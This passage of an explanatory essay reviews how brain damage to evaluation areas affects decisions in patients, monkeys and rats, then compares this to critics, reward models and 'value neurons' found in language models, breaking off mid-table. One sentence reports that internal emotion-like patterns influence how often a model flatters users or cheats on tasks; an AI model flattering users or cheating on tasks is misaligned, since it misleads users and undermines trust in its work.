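Animal experiments can test the learning explanation more directly, because researchers choose what to damage. In older experiments, monkeys failed at reversal learning after surgeons removed their orbitofrontal cortex by suction. But suction also cuts nerve fibres that pass through the area to other parts of the brain. Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, instead injected seven monkeys with a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares these fibres. The toxin destroyed about 77 per cent of the orbitofrontal cortex on average.

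Monkeys with toxin lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex learned which of two objects hid food, and the researchers then switched the food to the other object nine times. These monkeys adapted as quickly as 12 that had not had surgery. In an earlier experiment, three monkeys with the same area removed by suction had made far more errors. The monkeys with toxin lesions were also as afraid of a toy snake as healthy monkeys were, whereas suction had made monkeys less fearful.

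Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage did badly on a different test. All the monkeys had learned that some objects hid one food and some hid another. Before the test, the researchers let them eat as much as they wanted of one food. Healthy monkeys then chose mostly the objects that hid the other food. The monkeys with orbitofrontal damage changed their choices much less, whether the damage came from the toxin or from suction.

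To test whether cut fibres had caused the trouble with reversals, Rudebeck and colleagues removed a narrow strip at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex in three monkeys. This alone impaired reversal learning and reduced the monkeys' fear of snakes. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues later traced some of the fibres cut by suction surgery and found that they supply the anterior cingulate cortex with the chemical messenger acetylcholine (*Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, 2024).

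Rudebeck and his colleagues point out that damage to the nearby ventral prefrontal cortex impairs reversal learning but not the food test. This double dissociation means the food test isn't simply the harder of the two. Monkeys therefore rely on partly different brain areas to change course after bad results and to update what a food is worth when they are full.

vmPFC patients fail a version of the food test as well. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* adds two details to the experiment in which patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. They had learned normally which actions produced which foods, and they rated the food they were full of as normally as anyone else did. So they had learned what each action brought, and when asked, they could say how much they now liked the food. Their choices did not reflect that answer. The three patients who could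 name the bad decks in the gambling task and kept choosing them showed the same gap between what they said and what they chose.

The monkey results also make it less certain that damage to the vmPFC causes patients' trouble with reversals. As *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes, human brain injuries usually damage passing fibres as well as nerve cells. The damage from a tumour operation or a burst aneurysm may therefore resemble the damage from suction more than that from the toxin. Patients would still have trouble learning from changed payoffs, but the cause could be that the injury has cut off other areas, rather than the loss of the vmPFC itself.

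### Rats that learn at one port and choose at another

In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) separated learning from choosing within a single task. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. The left choice port, for example, usually opens the left outcome port, but on a fifth of turns it opens the right one. The rat must then enter whichever outcome port has opened. One outcome port gives a drop of water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these chances swap at unpredictable moments.

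The rat therefore learns what the outcome ports are worth but chooses only between the choice ports, whose values it has to work out. If the left outcome port is worth 0.8 and the right one 0.2, the left choice port is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the right choice port is worth 0.32. These rats planned in this way, unlike the people who played the similar Two-Step task for Holton and colleagues.

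The researchers recorded 477 signals from the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats, each from one nerve cell or a few neighbouring ones. About 36 per cent of the signals varied with the value of the outcome port. Only 7 per cent varied with the difference in value between the two choice ports, and 13 per cent with the value of the port the rat had chosen. So the signals mostly carried the values a rat needs for learning.

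In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the area for short periods. Silencing it while the rat was getting its result made the next choice less well planned. Silencing it from then until the next choice had no clear effect (p = 0.64).

The details of the first effect show what kind of learning fault it was. Miller and colleagues used a model in which the rat updates the value of an outcome port like this:

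$$V_{\text{new}} = a\,V_{\text{old}} + b\,R + (1 - a - b)\,\bar{V}$$

R is 1 if the rat gets water and 0 if it doesn't, and the last term pulls the value towards the average for a rat that chooses at random, here 0.5. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and the rat gets no water. A port worth 0.8 drops to 0.4, and a port worth 0.2 drops to 0.1, so the rat's earlier experience still makes a difference of 0.3. If silencing reduces a to 0.1, the new values are 0.28 and 0.22, a difference of only 0.06. The latest result counts as much as before, but the rat has lost most of what it knew from earlier turns. As in this example, the latest result influenced the real rats' next choice about as much as usual, but the two results before it had less influence.

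A person with this fault would rely too much on the latest card. Julie Stout's model suggested that vmPFC patients do this, but the patients' good results with the reordered decks count against that explanation.

### From rats and monkeys to patients

The human vmPFC may still play a part in choosing, despite the results of the rat experiment. Researchers don't agree on which part of a primate's brain corresponds to the rat's orbitofrontal cortex. Miller and his colleagues suggest that the rat's may do work that primates divide between the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Other experiments also had different results. When researchers disrupted the orbitofrontal cortex in mice and monkeys that were choosing between drinks of different flavours, the animals chose worse on those same turns. The rats in Miller's experiment only ever got plain water. *Theory Change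 in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes nerve cells in the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex that track the value of each drink on offer, which is the information an animal needs to choose between them.

The animal and patient studies differ in brain region as well as species. Most of these animal studies concern the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the brain, while the patients' injuries also include the inner surface. Miller's article reviews work in monkeys and people that found different problems after damage to each area. Orbitofrontal damage made it harder to credit a reward to the choice that produced it, while vmPFC damage made it harder to choose between values already learned. This division of jobs is in doubt because those lesions had also cut passing fibres. When researchers damaged either area in monkeys with a toxin that spares the fibres, neither problem appeared, although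 damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex did impair the assignment of credit.

Patients' injuries also differ greatly in size. Lesions averaged 2.7 cubic centimetres across all of Gueguen's patients, including those with damage elsewhere, compared with 49 in Henri-Bhargava's vmPFC group. The larger injuries probably damaged several of these areas and the connections between them.

### Can one fault explain both?

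A learning fault explains the gambling results better than a judging fault does. If patients' values were merely noisy, they should have done badly with the reordered decks too. But people don't have to learn anything to say which of two puppies they prefer, so a learning fault can't easily explain why patients contradict themselves. Yu and her colleagues raise the possibility that healthy people stay consistent partly by remembering their earlier choices, but in Henri-Bhargava's study, patients with worse memories did not make more errors.

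A single fault might cause both problems. Henri-Bhargava and her colleagues suggest that learning and choosing both require anticipating what an outcome will be worth. If so, the patients who contradict themselves most should also do worst at reversal learning. Eight of the vmPFC patients had taken both tests. One of them made 59 preference errors, about twice the average, but was close to the healthy average at reversals. Among the other seven, those who made more preference errors tended weakly to do worse at reversals (p = 0.19). Eight people are too few to be sure, but the one exception and the monkeys with toxin lesions both suggest that one ability can be impaired without the other.

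Elliot's behaviour is harder to explain by either fault. Unsteady preferences might have kept him driving from restaurant to restaurant, since his favourite could have changed on the way, but the patients in the preference experiments decided as quickly as anyone else. Trouble learning from bad results might explain why he went from one business to another, but his friends had warned him about the venture in which he lost his savings, so he didn't need to learn from a series of losses to see the danger.

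## Can damage to evaluation make some decisions better?

In the studies so far, faulty evaluation has mostly made decisions worse. But healthy people also make systematic mistakes when they evaluate plans, and damage might remove some of these mistakes. For example, the man who judged his three savings plans only by their promised gains always chose the worst one. An injury that made him score all three equally could help him, because he would then pick at random and do better on average.

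Damasio describes a patient whose vmPFC damage may have helped him drive on an icy road. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded, but he remembered not to brake and drove on safely. Plenty of people with healthy brains also stay calm on ice, so the story doesn't show that his injury helped. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) retells the story, then uses a series of small bets to test whether such damage can improve decisions.

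### Twenty coin tosses

Each player started with $20, which they would exchange for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds, they could keep a dollar or invest it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so the average return was

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2.50 = 1.25$$

Investing was therefore worth 25 cents more than keeping the dollar. Someone who invested every time could expect to finish with $25, and had only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

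Shiv and colleagues tested 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion. Eight had orbitofrontal damage, four had damage to the right insula or to nearby cortex that senses the body, and three had damage to the amygdala. The comparison groups were 19 healthy people and seven patients with dorsolateral prefrontal damage.

| | Emotion-related damage | Healthy people | Dorsolateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
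| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| After a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| After a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested in most rounds at first, but the two comparison groups grew more cautious as the game went on. The result of the last toss gives no reason to refuse the next bet, though a cautious person might reasonably refuse this bet anyway. The patients with damage to emotion-related brain areas avoided the mistake of letting the last toss affect their next decision. The eight with orbitofrontal damage invested after 79.8 per cent of their losses, so the other patients' injuries do not account for the result.

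The final sums exaggerate the benefit, because luck also affected them. Based on how often each group invested, the patients could expect to finish with about $24.19, and the other two groups with about $22.88 and $23.04. The patients' better choices were worth a little over a dollar.

Every bet in this game was a good one, so we can't tell from the results whether a patient judged the bets correctly or would have bet on anything. If tails had paid only $1.50, someone who still invested 84 per cent of the time could expect to finish with about $15.80. The same patients had all done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, where taking such risks loses money. Loewenstein told Discover that the stock market pays people for taking risks, but that in other situations they can lose their jobs and families by doing so.

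### Losing the fear of losses

A study of amygdala damage comes closer to separating good judgement from a taste for betting. According to Caltech, most people accept an even chance of winning $20 or losing $5, but refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. The second bet still gains $2.50 on average. Economists call this reluctance loss aversion, and a simple way to describe it is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}G - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda L$$

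where G is the possible gain, L is the possible loss, and λ is how heavily a lost dollar counts compared with a gained one. If λ is 2, the first bet scores 10 - 5 = 5, and the second scores 10 - 15 = -5. If λ is 1, the second bet scores 2.5, and the person accepts it.

De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010), in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, offered bets like these to two people whose amygdalae had been destroyed by a rare genetic disease. Both behaved as though λ were about 1. They still responded normally to changes in a bet's average return and risk, so they weren't just accepting every bet. The damage seems to have changed how they weighed losses against gains while leaving other parts of their evaluation intact.

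However, amygdala damage does not remove every bias. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010) reports tests on two people whose amygdalae had degenerated because of Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition present from birth. The two patients gambled more than other people, but describing a choice as a gain or a loss still swayed them in the usual way.

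Loss aversion isn't always a mistake. Someone who can take many small bets will give up money by refusing favorable ones. But if their last $15 has to buy food until payday, losing it may hurt them more than winning $20 would help.

### The man who won £114

*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient, MJ, who beat everyone else in the study at a betting game. A fall onto railings 29 years earlier had damaged his vmPFC on both sides. The researchers compared him with 33 healthy people and 16 patients who had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, on only one side.

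On each of up to 160 turns, players chose red or blue and then bet between £1 and £20 on their choice. Each colour had either a 70 or a 30 per cent chance of winning, and these chances could change every 8 or 16 turns. They varied independently, so both colours could be good or both bad. A £20 bet on a good colour gained £8 on average, while one on a bad colour lost £8. Players therefore had to judge how likely their colour was to win, as well as which colour was better.

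MJ won £114, compared with averages of £13.97 for healthy people and £8.24 for the other patients. He was not significantly better at choosing colours, winning on 57 per cent of turns, compared with 52 per cent for healthy people. His advantage came from betting more when he was likely to win.

Healthy people let irrelevant things affect their bets. They tended to bet about as much as they had on the turn before, even after switching colours. They also bet less when the colour they rejected looked good too. If both colours are good, a player may be unsure which is better, but should still bet high on either. MJ's bets depended less on his previous bet than healthy people's did, and more on the value of the colour he chose. The value of the rejected colour affected his bets about as much as theirs.

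The patients with damage on one side were less prone to both mistakes, yet they won no more than healthy people. They bet more overall, but were no better at matching their bets to their chances of winning.

MJ showed poorer judgement outside the game. He kept a demanding job, but he sometimes hugged strangers and could lose his temper for up to an hour over very little. He might take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, similar to Elliot's trouble choosing a restaurant. Unlike Shiv's patients, MJ performed normally on the Iowa Gambling Task, so his case doesn't show the same fault helping in one game and hurting in another.

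MJ is also only one person, and nobody tested him before his injury, so he may always have been good at betting. The blow put him in a coma for two weeks and may have caused damage that the scans missed. Still, in Dolan's article *Study suggests that prefrontal cortex damage can have a paradoxical effect* (2021), Manohar suggests that the damaged areas normally construct people's biases.

### A bias that grew

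Pujara, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage alters relative risk tolerance*, found that vmPFC damage increased a well-known bias called the reflection effect. If the vmPFC constructs biases, damage to it should shrink them. In an example of the reflection effect, many people would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average, but would risk an even chance of losing $100 to avoid a sure loss of $40.

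Healthy people in this study gambled in 30.3 per cent of choices about gains and 61.0 per cent of choices about losses. Five vmPFC patients gambled in 15.8 and 69.5 per cent, respectively. The study used no real money, but someone who always picked the option with the better average would have ended $900 ahead. The healthy people's choices were worth $638.50 and the patients' were worth $480, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

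The patients' choices changed smoothly with the size of the sure amount, so their evaluation seemed miscalibrated rather than noisy. As a group, they were about as likely to take a sure $8.25 as an even chance of $100. They were much more timid than Shiv's patients, who kept betting whatever happened. One difference is that Shiv's players watched each toss and saw the result, while Pujara's had to imagine the gamble. Schneider and Koenigs describe one possible explanation, that vmPFC patients react weakly to imagined outcomes. The sure amount would then dominate their choices, and they would tend to accept sure gains and avoid sure losses.

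A study of healthy people also counts against the idea that the vmPFC mainly produces bias. In *Excitatory stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces cognitive gambling biases*, researchers used a weak electric current to make the region more active, and participants gambled with less bias and won more.

### Sacrificing strangers and refusing money

Moral dilemmas provide the best-known evidence that vmPFC damage makes people coldly rational. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues asked six vmPFC patients whether they would, for example, push one person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five others. In 13 dilemmas that divided other people, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If healthy people said yes 30 per cent of the time, the patients would have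 said yes about 67 per cent of the time.

The patients gave normal answers about less direct harm, such as steering the boxcar away from five people and towards one. Like everyone else, they also refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and for saving more lives, but had too little feeling about the harm to settle a conflict between those rules.

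Trouble imagining the scene is a less likely explanation, because people with damage to the hippocampus, which helps people picture scenes, have the opposite tendency. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that these patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person.

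It is debatable whether the vmPFC patients' answers are better. Utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most good overall, would count many of these answers as improvements. As *Cold or calculating?* points out, many other people find such conclusions repugnant. Someone might also say yes because they care deeply about the five or because they care little about the one, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the person's motive.

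In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007) reports an experiment in which each participant received offers from 22 proposers. The vmPFC patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did, and so gave up more money. If the damage had left them to calculate without emotion, they should have accepted any offer of free money.

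Koenigs and Tranel think the patients couldn't control their anger at unfair treatment. This could fit with their responses to the moral dilemmas, because vmPFC patients often feel little for others but get angry easily when provoked. The moral dilemmas were also imaginary, whereas in the ultimatum game the patients themselves were treated unfairly.

Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino (2009), in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, tested another explanation, that the patients undervalue money they can't yet see. In most versions of the game, players see a number on a screen and are paid later. Seven vmPFC patients again rejected more unfair offers than other people. But when each offer came with an envelope of cash that they could keep if they accepted, they accepted as often as anyone else. This suggests that the patients' evaluators had undervalued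 the later payment. Anger may still have played a part, since cash in the hand could outweigh it.

People who reject unfair offers may be giving up money to punish greed, which isn't obviously irrational. But punishment doesn't fully explain the vmPFC patients' choices, because rejecting a computer's offer punishes nobody, and the patients, unlike healthy people, didn't treat unfair offers from a person differently from random offers from a computer. The patients aren't indifferent to money in general either. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study in which vmPFC patients shared less money with strangers than other people did.

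### Sooner or later

If vmPFC patients undervalue later payments, they should also prefer a small sum now to a larger one later. Researchers often describe the present worth of a delayed sum as

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose someone can have £10 today or £20 in 30 days. If k is 0.01 per day, the £20 is worth about £15.40 to them now, so they wait. If k is 0.05, it is worth only £8, and they take the £10.

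Earlier studies of medial prefrontal damage each tested fewer than ten patients. One found no effect on impatience, while others found that patients were more impatient. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 patients with medial prefrontal damage, 17 with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people. Both patient groups were more impatient than healthy people but did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.82).

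So impatience is not specific to medial prefrontal damage. But when Su and colleagues mapped the injuries, they linked greater impatience to damage in two parts of the vmPFC, areas 13 and 25, and in the ventral striatum, so the vmPFC probably does affect how people value later rewards. The medial prefrontal patients' preferences were not clearly less certain than healthy people's. In this task, the damage seems to have shifted their evaluation towards immediate rewards rather than made it noisier, whereas Yu and colleagues found unsteady preferences.

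### Better by whose standard?

These studies judge choices by different standards:

| Task | What counts as a better choice | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Investing on coin tosses | A higher average return | The researchers |
| Bets after amygdala damage | A higher average return | The researchers, although a player may have good reason to fear a loss |
| MJ's betting game | Winning more money | The researchers, who told players to bet wisely |
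| Sure amounts and gambles | A higher average return | The researchers, using imaginary money |
| Moral dilemmas | More lives saved, for a utilitarian | A moral theory that many people reject |
| Unfair offers | More money for the player | The researchers, although players may also value fairness |
| Money now or later | Whatever the player prefers | The player |

Even with the same standard, an evaluator can suit one task and be miscalibrated for another. Healthy people tend to avoid a choice that has just cost them money. In the coin game this is a mistake, because each toss is independent and the odds are known. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the same caution helps, because a large penalty is evidence that the deck is bad. A person who reacts less to losses should do better in the first game and worse in the second, as Shiv's patients did. A failed business is more like a bad deck than an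 unlucky toss, since it may be evidence that the owner chose the wrong partner or plan.

The same choice can be good by one standard and bad by another. Someone who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 has done badly if only their own money matters, but may have done well if they wanted to punish an unfair offer. In daily life, people often have to set the standard themselves. In the betting game, the researchers told MJ to win as much money as he could, but at a restaurant he had to decide what he wanted from the meal.

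## What happens when the evaluator of an AI agent is weak or disabled?

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage from a stroke or an accident. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, and he seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning, Sutskever suggested "some kind of a value function thing".

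Sutskever told the story from memory and didn't name the man, who sounds like Elliot. Elliot lost all his savings and took two hours to get ready in the morning, which may be where the detail about socks comes from. The cause doesn't match, because Elliot's damage came from a tumour and the operation to remove it. Sutskever also said that the man felt no emotion and became extremely bad at making any decisions, and both claims go further than the published cases. Elliot's feelings were flat, but other vmPFC patients lose their tempers easily, and some reacted normally to disturbing pictures when they described them aloud. Elliot could still make decisions, some of them disastrous, since he started businesses and married again. The man in the story also seems to have lost only his emotions, whereas later patients imagined the future in less detail than healthy people and overlooked patterns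 in a board game.

Sutskever was cautious about the comparison too. He thought AI had no great counterpart to emotions, because developers made little use of value functions at the time. He suggested that evolution had built emotions into the way people value things, and that people may need them to be effective in the world. But emotions can also misfire, he added. Hunger, for example, is a poor guide for people surrounded by food, much like the out-of-date evaluator.

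### Learning without a critic

Sutskever explained what a value function, or critic, would add to the usual way of training models to reason. Usually, the model works through a problem in thousands of steps, a grader marks its final answer, and the training procedure uses that single mark to make every step more or less likely next time. With a critic, the model can start learning before it has a final answer. A chess player who loses a piece knows straight away that an earlier move was bad. Similarly, a model that spends 1,000 steps on a hopeless approach could learn to avoid it as soon as the approach fails.

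A common training rule looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\bigl(R - V(s)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the agent, and η sets how far they move. R is the final mark, V(s) is the critic's estimate of that mark in situation s, and the last term is the direction that makes step a more likely in that situation. If V(s) is 0.9, the rule makes the step slightly more likely when R is 1 and much less likely when R is 0. Without a critic, V(s) is zero, and the changes vary more from one attempt to the next but have the same average.

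This fits Sutskever's concession later in the conversation that anything an agent can do with a value function "you can do without, just more slowly".

The difference in speed can be large. Suppose one opening step gives a 60 per cent chance of a right answer and another gives 50 per cent. An agent that learns only whether its final answers are right has to try each step about 200 times before the difference is twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck. If a critic can score the position right after the opening step, with random errors of about 10 percentage points, about eight tries of each step are enough. But a critic this good may be hard to train. Patel mentioned an argument from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the reasoning model R1, that reasoning can branch in too many ways for a critic to learn what a half-finished attempt is worth. Sutskever expected deep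 learning to overcome this problem.

Elliot played the Iowa Gambling Task repeatedly and never improved, so his problem was more than slowness. He also couldn't try again after losing his savings, whereas an agent can make 200 attempts at a mathematics problem.

The timing also differs. Elliot learned to run a career and a household while his brain was healthy, and his judgement failed after he lost his evaluator at 35. If the evaluator had only helped him learn, he should have kept his old skills. He is more like an agent that loses an evaluator it still uses when it acts, although vmPFC patients also have trouble with some kinds of learning.

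### Evaluators in training and at work

AI developers use several kinds of evaluator:

| Evaluator | What it scores | When developers mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The situation an agent has reached | In training |
| Reward model | A finished output, as a person or another grader would score it | In training |
| Step-by-step reward model | Each step in a piece of reasoning | While the agent works |
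| Verifier | Whether an answer is right, for example by running a program's tests | While the agent works |
| Model judge | One output or several competing ones, using another language model | While the agent works |

These are the main uses, but a developer can also train an agent with a verifier, or use a reward model to pick the best of several outputs while the agent works.

If a company trains an agent with a critic and a reward model and then deletes both, the agent will behave exactly as it did before the deletion. In the training rule, the reward R and the critic's estimate V(s) affect only the changes to the agent's parameters θ, and the finished agent runs on θ alone. The company would need the critic and reward model again only to continue training.

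But if the manager also tastes every dish before it goes out, the customers may notice her absence that evening. Suppose an agent writes two fixes for a bug, each with a chance p of working, and an evaluator picks one. When exactly one of them works, the evaluator picks the right one with probability a. The chance that the agent hands in a working fix is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

Suppose an agent writes two fixes, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of working, and an evaluator picks one. Both fixes work 36 per cent of the time, and exactly one works 48 per cent of the time. With a perfect evaluator, the agent succeeds 84 per cent of the time. If the evaluator picks the working fix in 80 per cent of the cases where only one works, the success rate is 74 per cent. If it picks at random, the rate is 60 per cent, the same as writing a single fix. Disabling a perfect evaluator would therefore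 lower the agent's success rate by 24 percentage points, even though its fixes would be just as good. An evaluator that picked the working fix in only 30 per cent of those cases would lower the rate to about 50 per cent, so the agent would do better without it.

Some agents also rely on an evaluator to decide when to stop. An agent that revises its work until a verifier accepts it would submit its first draft if the verifier accepted everything. If the verifier accepted nothing, the agent would keep revising until it ran out of time, rather like Elliot driving from restaurant to restaurant.

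An agent with no separate evaluator may still judge its own plans. For example, a reasoning model can write that an approach looks hopeless and then try another. Researchers would have to find this kind of evaluation inside the model before they could disable it.

### Looking for a value function inside a language model

Patel suggested to Sutskever that a language model might pick up something like a value function in pre-training, when it learns to predict text. Sutskever thought it could, but wasn't certain. There is some evidence that language models contain related information. In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers describe internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. These patterns influence the model's preferences and how often it flatters users or cheats on tasks.

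In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a value function more directly. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. Xu and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron. Most of their damage experiments used a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics, which has 3,584 neurons per layer.

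They fed the list from one layer into a probe, a small separate network that learned to predict whether the model would reach the right answer. After each token, the training procedure compared the probe's new estimate with its previous one:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

V(s_t) is the estimate after token t, and γ is almost 1. If the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7, δ is about 0.1. At the end, δ is the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the last estimate. If the last estimate was 0.7 and the answer is wrong, δ is -0.7. Training minimizes the squares of these differences, which moves each estimate closer to the next one and the last estimate closer to the result.

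Xu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by the total strength of the probe's connections to them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. The probe predicted about as well from fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons as from all of them. The researchers named the remaining ones value neurons, after brain cells that respond to how much a person or animal values something.

The researchers measured the predictions by how often the probe gave a higher score to a question the model went on to get right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Before the model had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. When the researchers asked the models to rate their own confidence, those ratings scored only 0.52 on average. Once a model had finished its answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

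The results also bear on Patel's question about pre-training. Xu and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with a version that had extra training in mathematics. The overlap they report implies that the two models share about 16 of their top 36 neurons, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Much of this information therefore seems to be in the model before reinforcement learning begins.

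### Setting one neuron in a hundred to zero

To test whether the model depends on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them, about 36, to zero in a single layer. They then gave the model MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The undamaged model got 75.2 per cent right.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
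| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Neurons chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

Wanda is a method for deciding which parts of a network can safely be removed, based on the size of the weights and how active their inputs are. The next-token probe was like the value probe but learned to predict the next token instead of the final result. In layer 2, the researchers also tested four kinds of component that earlier studies had found to be unusually active or important. The largest drop in accuracy among these was only to 65.8 per cent.

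Damage to the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems, from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, and on science questions, from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent. But it had little effect on two tests of factual recall, with one score rising from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent and the other falling from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent.

Elliot could still reason through problems but chose badly in daily life, whereas the damaged model could no longer solve problems it used to solve. If value neurons are the model's evaluator, its reasoning depends on evaluation much more than Elliot's did.

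This could happen because a language model builds a single answer step by step, rather than writing out all its candidate answers and then picking one. Each step commits it to some approaches and rules out others, so in a long calculation, a poor judgement near the beginning can spoil everything that follows. As in value-guided search, evaluation would be part of generation, and a researcher couldn't remove one and leave the other intact.

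### Was it an evaluator?

The damage may also have disabled something other than an evaluator. Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary and mention two other factors that could explain them. A probe trained on a different set of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with positions that carry unusually large numbers, in which case setting them to zero would disrupt the model generally. The researchers also thank Nell Watson, who ran an independent replication after registering the plan in advance, for improving their understanding of the results.

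*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives a reason to take the first confound seriously. It re-examined a small set of neurons that other researchers had linked to hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. Those neurons came from large groups that tend to be active together, and the selection was only moderately stable across samples of data. A probe can pick one neuron from such a group and ignore others that carry much the same information, so the neurons it picks may predict hallucination well without being the only place where the model represents it.

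The next-token probe shows that a probe can find neurons that carry some information even if the model doesn't rely on them for it. Setting the neurons this probe used most to zero hardly changed the model's mathematics scores. If the model needed those neurons to predict the next token, the scores should have collapsed, because everything the model writes depends on that prediction. The value neurons clearly matter to the model's performance, but the reason may be something other than the value information they carry.

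The spared factual recall is weaker evidence than it looks, because many facts take only a few tokens to state, while a mathematics answer may need a hundred steps or more. If the damage caused a slip in 1 per cent of steps, a two-step answer would be free of slips 98 per cent of the time, but a 100-step answer only 37 per cent of the time. General damage could therefore ruin long calculations and spare short answers, just as a mild reading problem can affect rare words but not common ones. Xu and colleagues also tested recall for only one of the four layers they damaged, layer 2, where damage had harmed mathematics least.

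Whether value neurons evaluate plans is also debatable. Before the model begins to answer, there is no plan to evaluate, so the neurons can only carry information about how likely the model is to succeed. That information could just be how hard the question looks. Question length alone averaged 0.62 as a predictor, not far below the neurons' 0.67, and it outperformed them in the smallest model. A model that lost information about a question's difficulty or type might well answer wrongly even if it could still judge its options.

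Researchers can run cleaner lesion experiments on language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) damaged six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a task. They then selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to one task, replaced their activity with the activity from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on the remaining 45 tasks.

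| Damaged neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on different kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and computer code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about physical objects | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are double dissociations. For example, impairing language spared mathematics, and vice versa. But Han and colleagues separated tasks by subject matter, not by whether they involve producing a plan or judging one. So there is no comparable evidence yet that generation and evaluation happen in different parts of a language model.

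### The same writer with different scorers

Researchers can also test the role of evaluation by changing the evaluator that works alongside a model and leaving the model itself unchanged. Xu and colleagues did this with a second probe. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each one. If three out of ten attempts succeed before a paragraph and eight out of ten succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of success by 0.5. The probe learned to predict these changes from the model's internal state. The researchers called the neurons that the probe relied on "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected.

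They then used this probe as a step-by-step reward model. At the end of each paragraph, the language model wrote four possible continuations, a scorer picked one, and the model continued from there. The researchers compared several scorers on MATH500 using the same language models, so any difference in results comes from the choice of continuation.

| How the scorer picked a continuation | Average of three models | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
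|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.1% | 74.8% | 46.3% |
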